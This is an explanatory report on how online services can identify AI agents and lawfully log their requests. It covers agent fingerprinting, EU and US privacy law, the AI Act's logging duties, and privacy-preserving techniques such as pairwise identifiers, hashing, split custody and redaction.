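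When an identifier is missing, a service can sometimes work out which product an agent is from its behaviour. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) had seven browsing agents and 56 students book flights, shop and post in forums on a test website. Some agents pasted whole passages instead of typing, or jumped straight to a button without moving the mouse across the page. A program trained on these habits detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's bot detection caught one. However, Wang and colleagues warn that future agents may behave more like people. The service would also have to record how every visitor, human or agent, types and scrolls, which is a serious intrusion on privacy to learn only the product's name.

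In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) identified hidden scrapers, the programs that collect web pages for chatbots, without help from the companies that run them. They built 20 websites that gave each visiting scraper different invented facts, then asked 18 chatbots about the sites. If a chatbot repeated the facts given to one scraper, that scraper was probably supplying it with data. The experiment revealed several connections between scrapers and chatbots that the companies had not disclosed. Like the study of browsing habits, this method can help a service identify the company but not the user who asked the question.

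Self-hosted agents leave the fewest leads, since there may be no outside company to ask. The airline would have to rely on the payment card, the customer account or the passenger's name. These might be enough to find who was responsible for buying a ticket, but a forum that lets people post without an account has no comparable records.

It is tempting to treat a missing identifier as a warning sign. Whether this is reasonable depends on how many honest agents supply one. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 agents are abusive and that 5% of those identify themselves. The numbers are again invented:

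| Honest agents that identify themselves | Honest agents without an identifier | Abusive agents without an identifier | Share of unidentified agents that are abusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 693 | 9.5 | 1.4% |
| 95% | 49.5 | 9.5 | 16% |

In the first case, the service learns almost nothing from a missing identifier, since 1% of all agents were abusive anyway. Current disclosure figures are much closer to this case. In the second case, a missing identifier would justify an extra check, such as asking the customer to confirm the purchase. But a service that refused every unidentified agent would still turn away about five honest agents for each abusive one, along with any human visitors it mistook for agents.

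## What the law permits and requires services to keep

Advice to log agents' requests "where permissible" leaves services to check whether the law lets them store a truthful identifier, and for how long. In the European Union, a service needs a reason for keeping each kind of personal data and must delete the data when that reason no longer applies. In the United States, the recipient of a message can usually record it, though state laws add conditions. Neither has a general rule requiring services to log which agent contacted them.

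### When an agent identifier is personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. It applies to companies established in the EU and to foreign companies that offer goods or services to people there. A&L Goodbody's *CJEU rules IP addresses may constitute personal data* notes that the definition includes online identifiers that can identify a person directly or indirectly. If an agent works for one person, its identifier may identify that person.

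Two judgments of the Court of Justice of the EU deal with identifiers that only a third party can link to a person. In the first, *Case C‑582/14 Breyer* (2016), the German politician Patrick Breyer objected to federal government websites storing visitors' IP addresses. Only the visitors' internet providers knew who had been using each address. The Court held that an IP address is personal data for a website operator who has legal means of identifying the visitor with the internet provider's help. German law didn't let internet providers give names directly to websites, but the Court found it sufficient that the operator could seek them through the authorities after a cyberattack.

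According to CMS's *Are dynamic IP addresses personal data?*, under the judgment an IP address isn't personal data for an operator if the law prohibits identification, or if identification would take disproportionate time, money and labour.

The second case, usually called *EDPS v SRB*, began with the collapse of a Spanish bank in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, collected comments from former shareholders and creditors and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with the names removed. Such data is pseudonymised, meaning that it no longer names anyone but somebody holds the information that would restore the names. *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU's summary of the ruling, explains that pseudonymised data is not personal data for everyone in every case, because a recipient may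 have no realistic way of identifying the people concerned. The Court didn't need to decide whether Deloitte had a realistic way of doing so. The case concerned the rules for EU institutions, but Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025) explains that the ruling applies equally to the GDPR, whose definition of personal data is essentially identical.

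Suppose the airline logs a fare search from run-7f3a, and only the travel agency can look up whose run it was. The identifier is personal data for the agency. Whether it is personal data for the airline depends on whether the airline has a realistic way of getting the name. Mondaq's *Major contributions by the CJEU on the concepts of pseudonymisation* quotes the Court's test, which covers "all the means reasonably likely" to be used, considering cost, time and available technology. A contract that lets the airline demand names in fraud cases would count towards identifiability, as would a legal route through the police. If the agency deletes its lookup table the same evening and the search is ordinary, the airline can fairly argue that the entry is anonymous.

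The airline's reason for keeping the identifier weakens this argument. If the airline stores run-7f3a so that somebody can find the responsible customer later, it can hardly claim that nobody is reasonably likely to do so.

The rest of the entry matters too. A search for one step-free seat to Oslo, returning the next evening, might identify a person even if the run number doesn't. The Court also held in *EDPS v SRB* that comments expressing a personal opinion relate to their author, as Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) reports. Free text in which an agent passes on its user's views probably relates to the user in the same way. This table applies the tests to several entries the airline might hold:

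| What the airline logs | Probable status for the airline |
|---|---|
| A run that checks fares for the agency's own market research | Not personal data, unless it points to an employee |
| A run number and an ordinary search, with no realistic route to a name | Arguably not personal data |
| The same entry, when the airline can get the name by contract or through the authorities | Personal data |
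| A traveller code that returns month after month | Probably personal data, since the airline can recognise one customer |
| A run number that also appears on a booking with a passenger's name | Personal data, including that run's earlier searches |

The last row has the largest practical effect. If run-7f3a searches at 10:00 and books for A. Traveller at 10:02, the airline can link the name to the search. An airline that can't separate runs like this one from the others would be wise to treat its whole log as personal data.

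These answers remain unsettled because the judgments weren't about AI agents and regulators are still working out how to apply the newer one. In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, published draft guidelines on anonymisation. According to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the draft accepts that the same dataset can be personal data for one holder and anonymous for another. Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) notes that public consultation closed on 30 October.

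Lawmakers may also change the GDPR itself. The European Commission put its own interpretation of *EDPS v SRB* into a proposed reform, the Digital Omnibus, but the Council, which represents national governments, rejected that approach in February (Stalla-Bourdillon, 2026, *Cracking the Anonymisation Test*). According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the Council agreed in October to keep the existing definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation. It still has to negotiate with the European Parliament.

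### Why the identifier and the contents need separate reasons

Once a record is personal data, the service needs one of the GDPR's six legal grounds for keeping it. Three of them fit the airline:

- It needs some data to perform its contract with the passenger.
- It has a legal obligation to keep other data, such as invoices.
- It has a legitimate interest in keeping the data, for example to stop fraud or defend itself in a dispute.

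The third ground applies only if the interest is real and lawful, the data is necessary for it, and the interests of the people in the record do not outweigh it. Under the GDPR's introductory text, processing data for network and information security counts as a legitimate interest, as far as the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate.

In Breyer's case, the Court of Justice of the EU said that most German commentators read national law as requiring websites to delete visitors' data at the end of a visit unless they needed it for billing. The Court decided that national law could not narrow the legitimate-interests ground in this way, as Inside Privacy's *CJEU confirms dynamic IP addresses to be personal data* (2016) reports. A website may therefore be able to keep addresses after a visit to protect itself against attacks, and the same reasoning could cover agent identifiers.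 The website still has to show that its interest outweighs those of its visitors.

Consent is a less promising ground. Under the GDPR, it must be a specific and informed choice by the person concerned, and it is unsettled whether an agent can make that choice for its user by clicking "accept".

A good reason for keeping the identifier may not justify keeping the contents. To find an agent that sends a thousand requests a minute, the airline needs times, addresses, identifiers and outcomes, but not the destinations travellers searched for. It does need the contents to detect an attack hidden in the text of a request, but it may be able to scan the text on arrival and keep only the suspicious requests. Under the GDPR's minimisation rule, security could therefore justify keeping identifiers for a few months without justifying keeping everyone's searches for that long. The airline also can't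 collect the data for security and then freely use it to set prices, since a new purpose must be compatible with the original one or have its own legal basis.

The GDPR gives extra protection to data about health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and a few other subjects. To log requests that contain such data, a service needs more than a legitimate interest. It also needs one of a short list of exceptions, such as explicit consent or the need to establish or defend a legal claim. The list has no general exception for network security.

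The Court of Justice interprets these categories broadly. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it held that customers' details in online orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data, even if the medicine needs no prescription and may be for someone else. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), it held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together without separating them, the prohibition applies if even one item is sensitive. The prohibition could easily apply to a log of whole requests. If one traveller in fifty mentions a wheelchair or a medical condition, the airline needs a way to find those entries or a legal exception that covers them.

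Identifiers can be as sensitive as the contents of requests. On the Court's broad reading, a service that links the name of an agent for blind people to a particular customer may be storing health data, even if it keeps none of the agent's requests.

Identifiers and request contents can also have different retention periods. Under the GDPR, a service may keep data in identifiable form only as long as its purpose requires, with no fixed number of days. France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, recommended in 2021 that organisations generally keep logs of access to their systems for six months to a year. That is a useful guide for security records, but it wouldn't by itself justify keeping the text of every request. If the airline needs a search identifier for three months and the search terms for one day, it must be able to delete the terms and keep the rest, which may be difficult if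 its system stores each request as one block of text.

### Access, deletion and the person behind the agent

People have a right to see the personal data a service holds about them, and the service normally has a month to answer. A traveller who booked through two agents may know nothing about run-7f3a, and the airline may not know which of the unnamed searches in its logs were the traveller's. The GDPR doesn't require a service to collect more data just to identify someone. But if the traveller supplies the run number, perhaps from a receipt the agency sent, the airline may have to find the matching entries and check that the request is genuine.

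Garrigues' *Pseudonymized data personal data* notes that, after *EDPS v SRB*, a recipient who can't identify anyone may find it impossible in practice to answer a request for access or deletion. The airline might be in this position if it received only coded data, though the agency could still look up the traveller and answer requests about its own records.

The contents of a request can also concern several people. If an assistant tells an airline that its user is travelling with a colleague who has just had surgery, the log entry includes health data about the colleague, who may never have used the agent. The airline has to avoid revealing one person's private details when it answers the other.

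People can ask a service to delete their data, and can object to its use when the service relies on legitimate interests. The service can refuse either request if it needs the data for a legal claim, so a scammer can't use a deletion request to erase evidence of a disputed payment. Someone who only searched an airline's fares has a much better case for deletion, because the airline would have to explain why it still needs a record of that search.

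The airline must also tell people what it collects and who will receive it. In *EDPS v SRB*, the Court assessed this duty from the position of the organisation that collected the data, at the time of collection. If the airline plans to give coded logs to a research company, its privacy notice must therefore include that company, even if the researchers won't be able to identify anyone. It is also unsettled whether showing the notice to the agent is enough.

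### Limits on laws that force companies to keep records

EU law also restricts laws that would make every service log agents. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice struck down a directive that required telecommunications companies to keep data about everyone's calls, messages and locations for six months to two years. The directive excluded the contents of messages, but the Court still found the interference with privacy too great, because the data could reveal people's habits, movements and relationships, and the directive covered people with no connection to any crime.

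The Court was more permissive ten years later. *La Quadrature du Net* (2024) concerned Hadopi, a French authority that used IP addresses to pursue people who shared copyrighted works online. The Court's press release, reproduced as IEU Monitoring's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-470/21* (2024), says governments may require internet access providers to keep everyone's IP addresses to fight crime in general, provided that this doesn't allow precise conclusions about people's private lives. An address reveals much less when it is kept apart from a person's browsing history. According to OPI's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-470/21*, national law must ensure a "genuinely watertight separation" between different kinds of data.

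eucrim's *ECJ Ruled on Data Retention of IP Addresses in Piracy Cases* sees the judgment as a partial departure from the Court's earlier strictness. The digital rights group that brought the case is far more critical. La Quadrature du Net's *Surveillance and Hadopi* (2024) argues that the Court authorised mass, automated access to IP addresses linked to people's identities and to the content of a communication. The group's objection is mainly about what happens when an authority joins the separated data again.

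A law that forced every service to keep full agent identifiers with the contents of requests would do the opposite of what the Court allowed in 2024, and would require more revealing records than the directive the Court struck down in 2014. A duty to keep identifiers alone would be easier to defend, but a traveller code that lasts for years could reveal more than an IP address that changes every week. A law limited to high-value payments might be easier still. No judgment has settled exactly what such a law could require services to keep.

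The retention rulings mostly concern telecommunications companies, though in 2020 the Court applied similar reasoning to companies that host online content. The rulings restrict what governments may demand and don't prohibit an airline from keeping records for its own reasons. The rules may also change, since EDRi, in *CJEU saved the HADOPI* (2025), expected the European Commission to propose new retention legislation in 2026.

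### What the EU AI Act requires

The logging duties in the EU's AI Act apply to high-risk AI systems. The Act also uses different terms. Its "provider" is the company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells or launches it under its own name. Its "deployer" is an organisation or person using the system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. If the travel agency bought its booking agent from a software company, the software company would be the Act's provider and the agency its deployer.

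| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The developer, when designing a high-risk system | Make the system able to record events automatically throughout its life |
| 19 | The developer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26(6) | The organisation using the system | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for those that are high-risk because they form part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. A system already on the market by its date is generally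 covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

Six months is the minimum, and the retention period must also suit the system's purpose. *Article 26*, as published by the European Commission, makes an exception where other laws provide otherwise, "in particular in Union law on the protection of personal data". The Omnibus also keeps the GDPR in force for personal data processed under the Act. It is unsettled how far the GDPR could require a company to delete part of a log before six months have passed.

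The articles also do not explicitly require a log to include an agent's identifier or the full contents of a request. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logs must record events that help to identify risks and monitor how the system works. The Act lists minimum contents only for certain biometric identification systems, whose logs must include the times of use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the results.

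The logging duty does not cover a service that merely receives a request. When the agency's agent contacts the airline, the airline neither developed that agent nor uses it under its own authority. If the airline answers with its own AI agent, it is that agent's deployer, but it has a logging duty only if the agent is high-risk. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples of high-risk fields, none of which includes selling an ordinary plane ticket.

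A recruiter that uses an AI system to rank candidates would have to keep the system's logs, because the system is probably high-risk. If a job seeker's agent submits an application, those logs might include material from it. But the duty would come from the recruiter's own use of AI, so it would be the same if the applicant had filled in the form by hand.

Some personal agents may fall outside the duties on both the user's side and the service's side. A person who runs an agent at home for private errands isn't a deployer under the Act, and the shops that the agent visits have no duty to log it. An agent that can do almost anything is harder to classify, because its status depends largely on the purpose its developer intends. The Omnibus lists "Agentic AI" among the codes for the bodies that certify high-risk systems, but this doesn't make every agent high-risk.

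The Omnibus also lets the EU's AI Office, a department of the European Commission, order certain companies to retain data when it checks whether they comply with the Act. This power covers AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, and AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. A large company could therefore be ordered to retain data from its agent even if it has no permanent logging duty. An airline that receives the agent's requests would not be subject to such an order unless its own AI were also covered.

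### Recording requests in the United States

The US federal Wiretap Act prohibits intercepting the contents of electronic communications, but a party to a communication may record it unless the purpose is to commit a crime or another legal wrong. An airline is a party to a request that an AI agent sends it, so it can generally store both the agent's identifier and the contents of the request without breaking this law.

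A website faces more legal risk when it hires an outside company to detect bots, record sessions or store logs, as many do. California's wiretap law lets people sue anyone who reads messages in transit without the consent of everyone involved, and the damages can be $5,000 for each violation. Federal trial judges in California have disagreed about how to treat these vendors. In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), the judge treated the vendor as a tool of the website, like a tape recorder. In *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023), another judge asked whether the vendor was capable of using the data for its own purposes. Under the second approach, an airline is safer if its contract and systems prevent the logging company from using travellers' requests to improve its own products.

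A separate California provision restricts devices and processes that record addressing and routing information, but not contents. Police originally used such devices to record which numbers a telephone called. In *Greenley v. Kochava* (2023), a federal judge let a claim proceed on the theory that software in a phone app could count as such a device or process. Other judges have been more skeptical of similar claims against ordinary websites. A lawyer could try to apply this provision to agent identifiers and the wiretap provision to request contents, so a US service may also need to consider identifiers and contents separately. It is doubtful that either claim would succeed against a website that logs its own incoming requests, and it is unclear whether an agent can consent for its user.

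The Stored Communications Act, another federal law, limits when companies that provide communications services to the public may disclose stored messages. It has little effect on an airline's ticket website. Passengers sued JetBlue after it gave their records to a government contractor, and a federal court in New York held in 2005 that selling tickets online did not make JetBlue a communications provider. The act is much more likely to cover an email company or a social network that receives messages from agents.

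The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR, but about twenty states have broad privacy laws. California's covers persistent identifiers that can be used to recognise a consumer or device over time and across services, a description that fits a long-lived traveller code quite well. A company covered by the law must tell people how long it intends to keep each category of data, or how it decides, and may not keep the data longer than reasonably necessary for the purpose it disclosed. People can ask to see their data or have it deleted, but the company may keep what it needs to complete a transaction, maintain security or meet a legal obligation.

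California treats the contents of emails and text messages as sensitive unless the company holding them was the intended recipient. An airline would usually be the intended recipient of an order sent to it, but a company that stored messages between two agents might not be.

Maryland lets companies collect only the data reasonably necessary for a product or service the consumer requested, which makes it harder to justify keeping search records for unrelated research. Several states relax access and deletion duties for pseudonymous data if the company keeps the identifying information separately and controls access to it. Some state laws also exempt airlines in whole or in part, because federal law governs their prices, routes and services.

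A company must stop deleting relevant records once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. Lawyers call this a legal hold. If the traveller's lawyer writes to a US airline about the business-class ticket, the airline must keep its record of the order, even if it normally deletes such records the next day. Under the federal rules of civil procedure, if a party loses relevant electronic records because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve them, a court can order measures to repair the harm. The court can impose the most severe penalties, such as telling the jury to assume that the lost record was unfavourable to that party, only if the party intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence.

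A legal hold usually covers records relevant to a particular dispute, but the order to preserve ChatGPT conversations shows how broad a hold can become. The duty to preserve applies to records that already exist or that the company would ordinarily create, so an airline that never logs search terms doesn't normally have to start because a customer might sue.

### What contracts add

A contract can prohibit a service from keeping records that the law would allow. If the airline offers fares to the agency through a private interface, their agreement may make the agency's requests confidential, limit how the airline uses them or set a date for deleting them. These terms protect the agency's business as well as its customers, because a competitor would learn a lot from the routes and price limits that the agency's agents try first.

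Merchants that accept card payments agree by contract to follow the payment card industry's security standard, which forbids them to store a card's three- or four-digit security code after the bank authorises the payment, even in encrypted form. An airline that logged each booking request in full could break this rule without anyone noticing. It has to remove the code before logging the request, even if it has other reasons to keep the contents.

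Zero-retention terms, under which some AI companies store nothing for approved customers, bind only the companies that signed them. If a travel agency has such terms only with the company that hosts its language model, an airline can still keep the orders it receives from the agency's AI agents, so the agency shouldn't tell its customers that nobody keeps their requests. To prevent this, the agency would need similar terms with the airline and every other service its agents contact.

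The GDPR requires a contract when an EU airline hires a company to store logs on its behalf. The company must follow the airline's instructions and delete or return the data when the service ends. But a contract can't cancel a legal duty. Confidentiality agreements commonly allow disclosures that the law requires, and a promise to delete data won't usually excuse a company for destroying evidence after a lawsuit begins.

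### What an EU airline could keep about the booking

The airline in the example received a fare search and then, on 14 November 2026, an order for a non-cancellable business-class seat on 3 December. It could justify different parts of the record in different ways. The periods in this table are illustrations, since the GDPR doesn't set any:

| Data | Reason for keeping it | Likely legal ground | Possible period |
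|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier, time, address and outcome of the search | Detecting abuse and blocking the right run | Legitimate interests | Three to six months |
| Contents of the search | Fixing faults | Legitimate interests | A day or so |
| The order, with the full identifier and delegation chain | Settling who ordered what | Legitimate interests, and partly the contract | Until complaints become unlikely |
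| Ticket, passenger's name and invoice | Providing the flight and meeting tax rules | Contract and legal obligation | Often several years, in the booking and accounting systems |
| A request for wheelchair assistance | Providing the assistance | Contract or legal obligation, plus an exception for health data | Until the trip is over, or longer if a claim requires it |

Supporters of fuller logs most want the record in the third row, and it is fairly easy to defend because the order had a price, a passenger and consequences that someone might dispute. The airline should still ask whether it needs every identifier that connects the order to the traveller. If the agency can trace the traveller from its own run number, the airline may not need a traveller code that also lets it recognise the same person next year.

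"Until complaints become unlikely" could mean different dates. Card networks often let customers dispute a payment for about 120 days after the date of the service, which here would be until early April 2027. If German law governed the contract, the traveller could generally sue until the end of 2029. The airline could argue for the later date because it might need the order to defend itself. A regulator could answer that few bookings end in court, and that the ticket and invoice are enough for most of those that do. Keeping the full order for some months after the flight is easier to justify than keeping it for three years, but the GDPR has no fixed rule for choosing between them.

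If the traveller complains in January, the airline has a specific reason to keep the evidence longer. It can keep the order, its response and the related searches by run-7f3a until the dispute ends, while still deleting other travellers' records on schedule.

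## Ways to keep a useful record that reveals less

The airline may be able to justify keeping a search identifier for months and the search itself for a day, but only if its systems can separate the two. Engineers can separate them in several ways, and can also split the record among companies so that no single one holds all of it. All of these methods make investigations harder, and some fail in ways that are easy to overlook.

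### A different identifier for each service

A pairwise identifier lets the airline recognise run-7f3a on every visit without giving the hotel the same label. The agency can compute one with a keyed hash, which mixes a secret key into the fingerprint:

`identifier = HMAC-SHA-256(secret key, service name | instance)`

HMAC is a standard method for making keyed hashes. Here are three results, invented and cut to four characters:

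```
airline.example | run-7f3a   7be2
hotel.example   | run-7f3a   c90d
hotel.example   | run-2b91   41f6
```

If the airline and the hotel compare logs, they can't tell whether 7be2 belongs with c90d, with 41f6 or with neither, but the agency can. When the hotel reports c90d, the agency repeats the calculation for every run active that day until one gives c90d. It then puts the airline's name into the formula for that run and gets 7be2. A computer could check even 100,000 runs in less than a second.

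The secret key is essential. Without it, anybody could hash the hotel's name with every possible run number and look for a match, because a run number with four hexadecimal characters has only 65,536 possible values.

The OpenID Foundation's *OpenID Connect Core 1.0*, a common login standard, uses pairwise identifiers for people's accounts and requires that only the issuing company can reverse them. One of its sample formulas is an ordinary hash of the service, the account and a secret value. In *Core 8.1*, a comment on the standard, Dzhuvinov proposed pointing developers to HMAC instead of having them build their own method. The standard lets websites under common control share one identifier for each account, so a travel group that owned both the airline and the hotel could still match its records.

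Whoever holds the key can undo the separation. Connect2id's *Pairwise subject identifiers* describes login software that encrypts each user's ordinary identifier with a secret key, so anyone who stole that key could decrypt every pairwise identifier. The agency also has to keep its old keys, or the matching values, for as long as services keep their logs, so that it can answer questions about old entries.

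None of this helps if both companies also receive traveller-58c2, trace-abc or the same distinctive details.

The OpenID Foundation (2026) has also drafted an ephemeral identifier, which changes every time the user logs in. This prevents a service from following a person over time, but it also means an airline can't notice that one customer has abandoned two hundred bookings.

### Hiding the trace number and the delegation chain

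An auditor needs the trace number to link different companies' records, so the agency can't leave it out. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest encrypting it for a named auditor when the service doesn't need to link records itself. The agency encrypts trace-abc with the auditor's public key, and the airline stores the result without being able to read it. After a complaint, the auditor collects the entries from the airline and the hotel, decrypts them with the private key, and finds the same number in both.

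The agency has to encrypt the number afresh for each service, because sending everyone the same encrypted text would turn that text into a shared identifier. Good public-key encryption adds random data each time, so the results look unrelated. The airline can't check what is inside, so an agent could send nonsense and nobody would know until the auditor tried to read it. The companies must also agree on an auditor before anything goes wrong, and that auditor's key becomes worth stealing because it links everybody's errands.

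The delegation chain can reveal the agency's business as well as the traveller's. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that the data an organisation sends onward can show the rough size and shape of a job and who took part in it earlier. Companies already use similar tracing data to profile accounts, and attackers use it for reconnaissance. The draft's remedy is for an organisation to replace the chain at its own boundary with an opaque reference and keep the mapping to itself:

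```
before:  traveller-58c2 > assistant.example/s91 > agency.example/run-7f3a
after:   agency.example/ref-9c4e
```

The airline still knows whom to ask, but not that another company's assistant was involved, and it can't check whether everyone in the chain had authority to buy a €2,000 ticket. The agency could send the resulting limit of €500 without the names behind it, but the airline would have to trust the agency's figure.

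An opaque reference becomes useless if the agency deletes the mapping, goes out of business, or refuses to look up the reference because the answer would incriminate it. The agency should create a new reference for each job so that the airline can't track a traveller across jobs.

### Keeping a hash and storing the contents elsewhere

If the airline stored only a hash of the order, as Kühlewind and Birkholz would allow, the agency could keep the text under tighter control. In a dispute, the agency would produce the text, and the airline could use the hash to confirm that it had received the same text.

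The airline can't recover a lost order from its hash, and the agency might have a reason not to keep an order that shows its agent's mistake. A neutral company could hold the text instead. The airline could also encrypt the order, store it, and let an auditor hold the key, so that nobody else has to keep a copy. With either arrangement, the airline can no longer search its log for every order that contained a particular hidden instruction.

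A hash also hides much less than it seems to. In 2012 Ed Felten, then chief technologist at the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, explained that an analyst can find a hashed Social Security number by hashing all one billion possibilities and looking for a match. A ten-digit phone number has ten times as many:

`10¹⁰ = 10,000,000,000 possible numbers`

`10,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 guesses per second = 10 seconds`

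The speed is an assumption, but a good graphics card can exceed it. Orders can be even easier to guess. If an airline has 400 routes, 330 days on sale, four cabins and a choice of cancellable or not, there are only about a million possible orders. Adding the passenger's name makes guessing harder for a stranger, but not for someone who wants to know where a particular person is flying.

A salt is a random value that software adds before hashing. Programmers often store it next to the hash, and Felten accepted a commenter's objection that a salt stored this way doesn't stop anyone from guessing a particular number. It only prevents them from preparing the answers in advance. The added value must be secret, and there are two ways to arrange this:

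- With one secret key for the whole log, the same phone number always produces the same hash. The airline can count complaints about a number without storing it, but anyone who gets the key can try all ten billion numbers.
- With a new 128-bit random value for each record, kept with the contents and not in the log, identical orders produce different hashes. At a billion guesses a second, trying every value would take about 10²² years. The airline can verify an order that someone produces but can't match or count orders.

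This problem also affects signed requests. When an agent signs a digest of its order, it is signing an ordinary hash, so an airline that keeps the signature as evidence may also be keeping a hash that someone could use to work out the order by guessing. The agency can prevent this by putting a long random value in the order itself.

A hash that nobody can reverse still works as an identifier. In 2024, FTC staff cited a case against Nomi, a company that tracked shoppers by hashing the device numbers of their phones. The hash hid the device number but stayed the same on each visit. The staff also cited BetterHelp, an online counselling service that allegedly sent hashed email addresses to Facebook, knowing that Facebook would match them to its users. Registering only a hash in a transparency log still reveals that an interaction took place, and when.

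### Dividing the record between organisations

Another approach is split custody, in which the service holds the contents and the provider holds the name. The airline would know that run-7f3a searched for a flight to Oslo, and the agency would know that the run belonged to A. Traveller. This works reasonably well for a search but fails for the booking, because the order includes the passenger's name. It also fails whenever one company is both the service and the provider, as when Google's agent visits one of Google's own websites.

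He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, describe a much larger version that they helped to build for the Chinese state, with a public launch scheduled for the third quarter of 2026. It divides the link between an agent and a person:

| Who | What they hold | What they don't hold |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | A reference number and the person's identity | Which agents the person has |
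| State Information Center | The reference number and the person's agents | Who the person is |
| Services | Proof that a verified person is behind the agent, and a record of each call that required it | The reference number and the identity |

To trace an agent, a legal authority first makes the Center hand over the agent's reference number, then makes the Ministry convert it to a name. A thief who copied only one database would get either names or agents, but not the link between them.

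He and colleagues acknowledge the weaknesses. The separation depends on law and policy, and no technical control blocks an improper request, so a state that can compel both bodies can identify anyone. The system also verifies each person only once, after which they can link any number of agents. A fraudster could therefore pay to use someone else's identity, and the trace would lead to that person instead. To find out who was behind an agent, a victim has to persuade the authorities to start a trace.

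Cryptography could replace some of this trust. In a threshold scheme, a trace might need pieces of a key from three of five organisations. This would resist abuse better, as He and colleagues concede, but they expect the state would still appoint the organisations and that managing the keys nationally would be difficult.

An agent can also prove a single fact without revealing its identity. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a 2025 paper on agents' credentials, suggests that an agent could use cryptography to prove it is authorised to access medical data without showing who it is, though fitting this into existing standards remains hard. The airline could accept a €500 booking on the basis of such a proof, but it would also need some form of escrow to let anyone trace the agent later.

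### Redacting before storage

AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* advises customers to remove personal details before a log is stored, because everyone who opens the log later would otherwise see them. For example, an airline that receives an order in labelled fields can drop the passenger field and keep the route and cabin. Free text is harder to clean because software has to decide which words are personal.

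Redaction tools make many mistakes. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) tested several on criminal-case narratives. Microsoft's Presidio missed at least one name in 71.3% of cases, OpenAI's Privacy Filter in 66.6%, and OpenAI's GABRIEL, running on GPT-5.4, in 22.8%. The researchers were comparing these tools with their own, and a case narrative has more chances for error than a short order does. The first version of their own tool leaked race-related information in 30.0% of cases, which fell to 6.7% after they fixed errors found in testing. An airline should therefore test a redaction tool on its own kind of text before relying on it.

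Redaction tools also remove text that isn't personal data. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) examined tutoring transcripts in which Presidio had missed 159 names. About 65% of the 4,648 messages that the company's system had redacted were missing text that wasn't personal data. In an airline's log, "Florence" could be a passenger or a destination, and a ten-digit booking number looks like a phone number. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) therefore compares redaction designs on the personal data they catch and the business terms they preserve.

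Redaction can preserve the evidence of which agent did what. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) tested a method for identifying which agent wrote each part of a conversation among four to six agents. Replacing details such as names and email addresses with placeholders barely changed the method's accuracy.

Redaction can make other evidence unusable. If the agency signed a digest of the order, the redacted text no longer matches it, so the airline can't check the text against the digest. If the dispute is about a misspelt passenger name, redacting the name removes the evidence needed to settle it. Ezell and colleagues propose that developers keep complete logs for investigators and put redacted versions in incident reports. This preserves more evidence, but the sensitive log still exists.

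### Deleting the contents first

A service can also keep everything but delete the contents sooner than the identifiers. For example, a large service might receive 10 million requests a day, each with 2 kilobytes of identifier and metadata and 200 kilobytes of contents. Two hundred kilobytes is far more than a fare search needs, but plausible for agents that send documents or images.

`identifiers and metadata: 10 million × 2 KB = 20 GB a day`

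`contents: 10 million × 200 KB = 2,000 GB a day`

The service writes the same amount each day under every policy, but the policies differ in how much it holds at any one time and how much a thief could read. The last row assumes that 1% of requests are orders or similarly important actions.

| Policy | Total stored | Requests with readable contents |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything for 180 days | 363.6 TB | 1.8 billion |
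| Identifiers for 180 days, contents for 30 | 63.6 TB | 300 million |
| Identifiers for 180 days, contents for 7 | 17.6 TB | 70 million |
| The same, but contents of orders for 180 days | 21.1 TB | 87.3 million |

Keeping contents for only 7 days reduces storage and the number of exposed requests by more than 95%. At an assumed two cents per gigabyte a month, the storage bill falls from about $7,300 to about $350. A company with 10 million requests a day can afford either, so the reduced exposure is the better reason to delete contents early. All four policies still leave 1.8 billion identifiers in the log, which a thief could use to learn which agents visited and when.

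Whether these periods are long enough depends on how quickly people discover problems. The best figures come from break-ins to company networks. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, reports on investigations by Google's security firm Mandiant in 2025:

- The median intruder went undetected for 14 days. A 7-day limit would therefore have erased the contents of the earliest requests in at least half the cases.
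- For espionage, the median was 122 days. A service would usually still have the identifiers after 180 days, but a 30-day limit would have erased the earliest contents in most cases.
- Intruders using one tool, BRICKSTORM, remained for nearly 400 days, which is longer than any period in the table.

Kutscher recommends keeping logs well beyond the usual 90 days. People may take a different amount of time to notice an agent's mistake than a break-in. If the traveller orders on 14 November and notices the business-class ticket at check-in 18 days later, on 2 December, the 7-day policy will have deleted the order, but the policy in the last row will have kept it.

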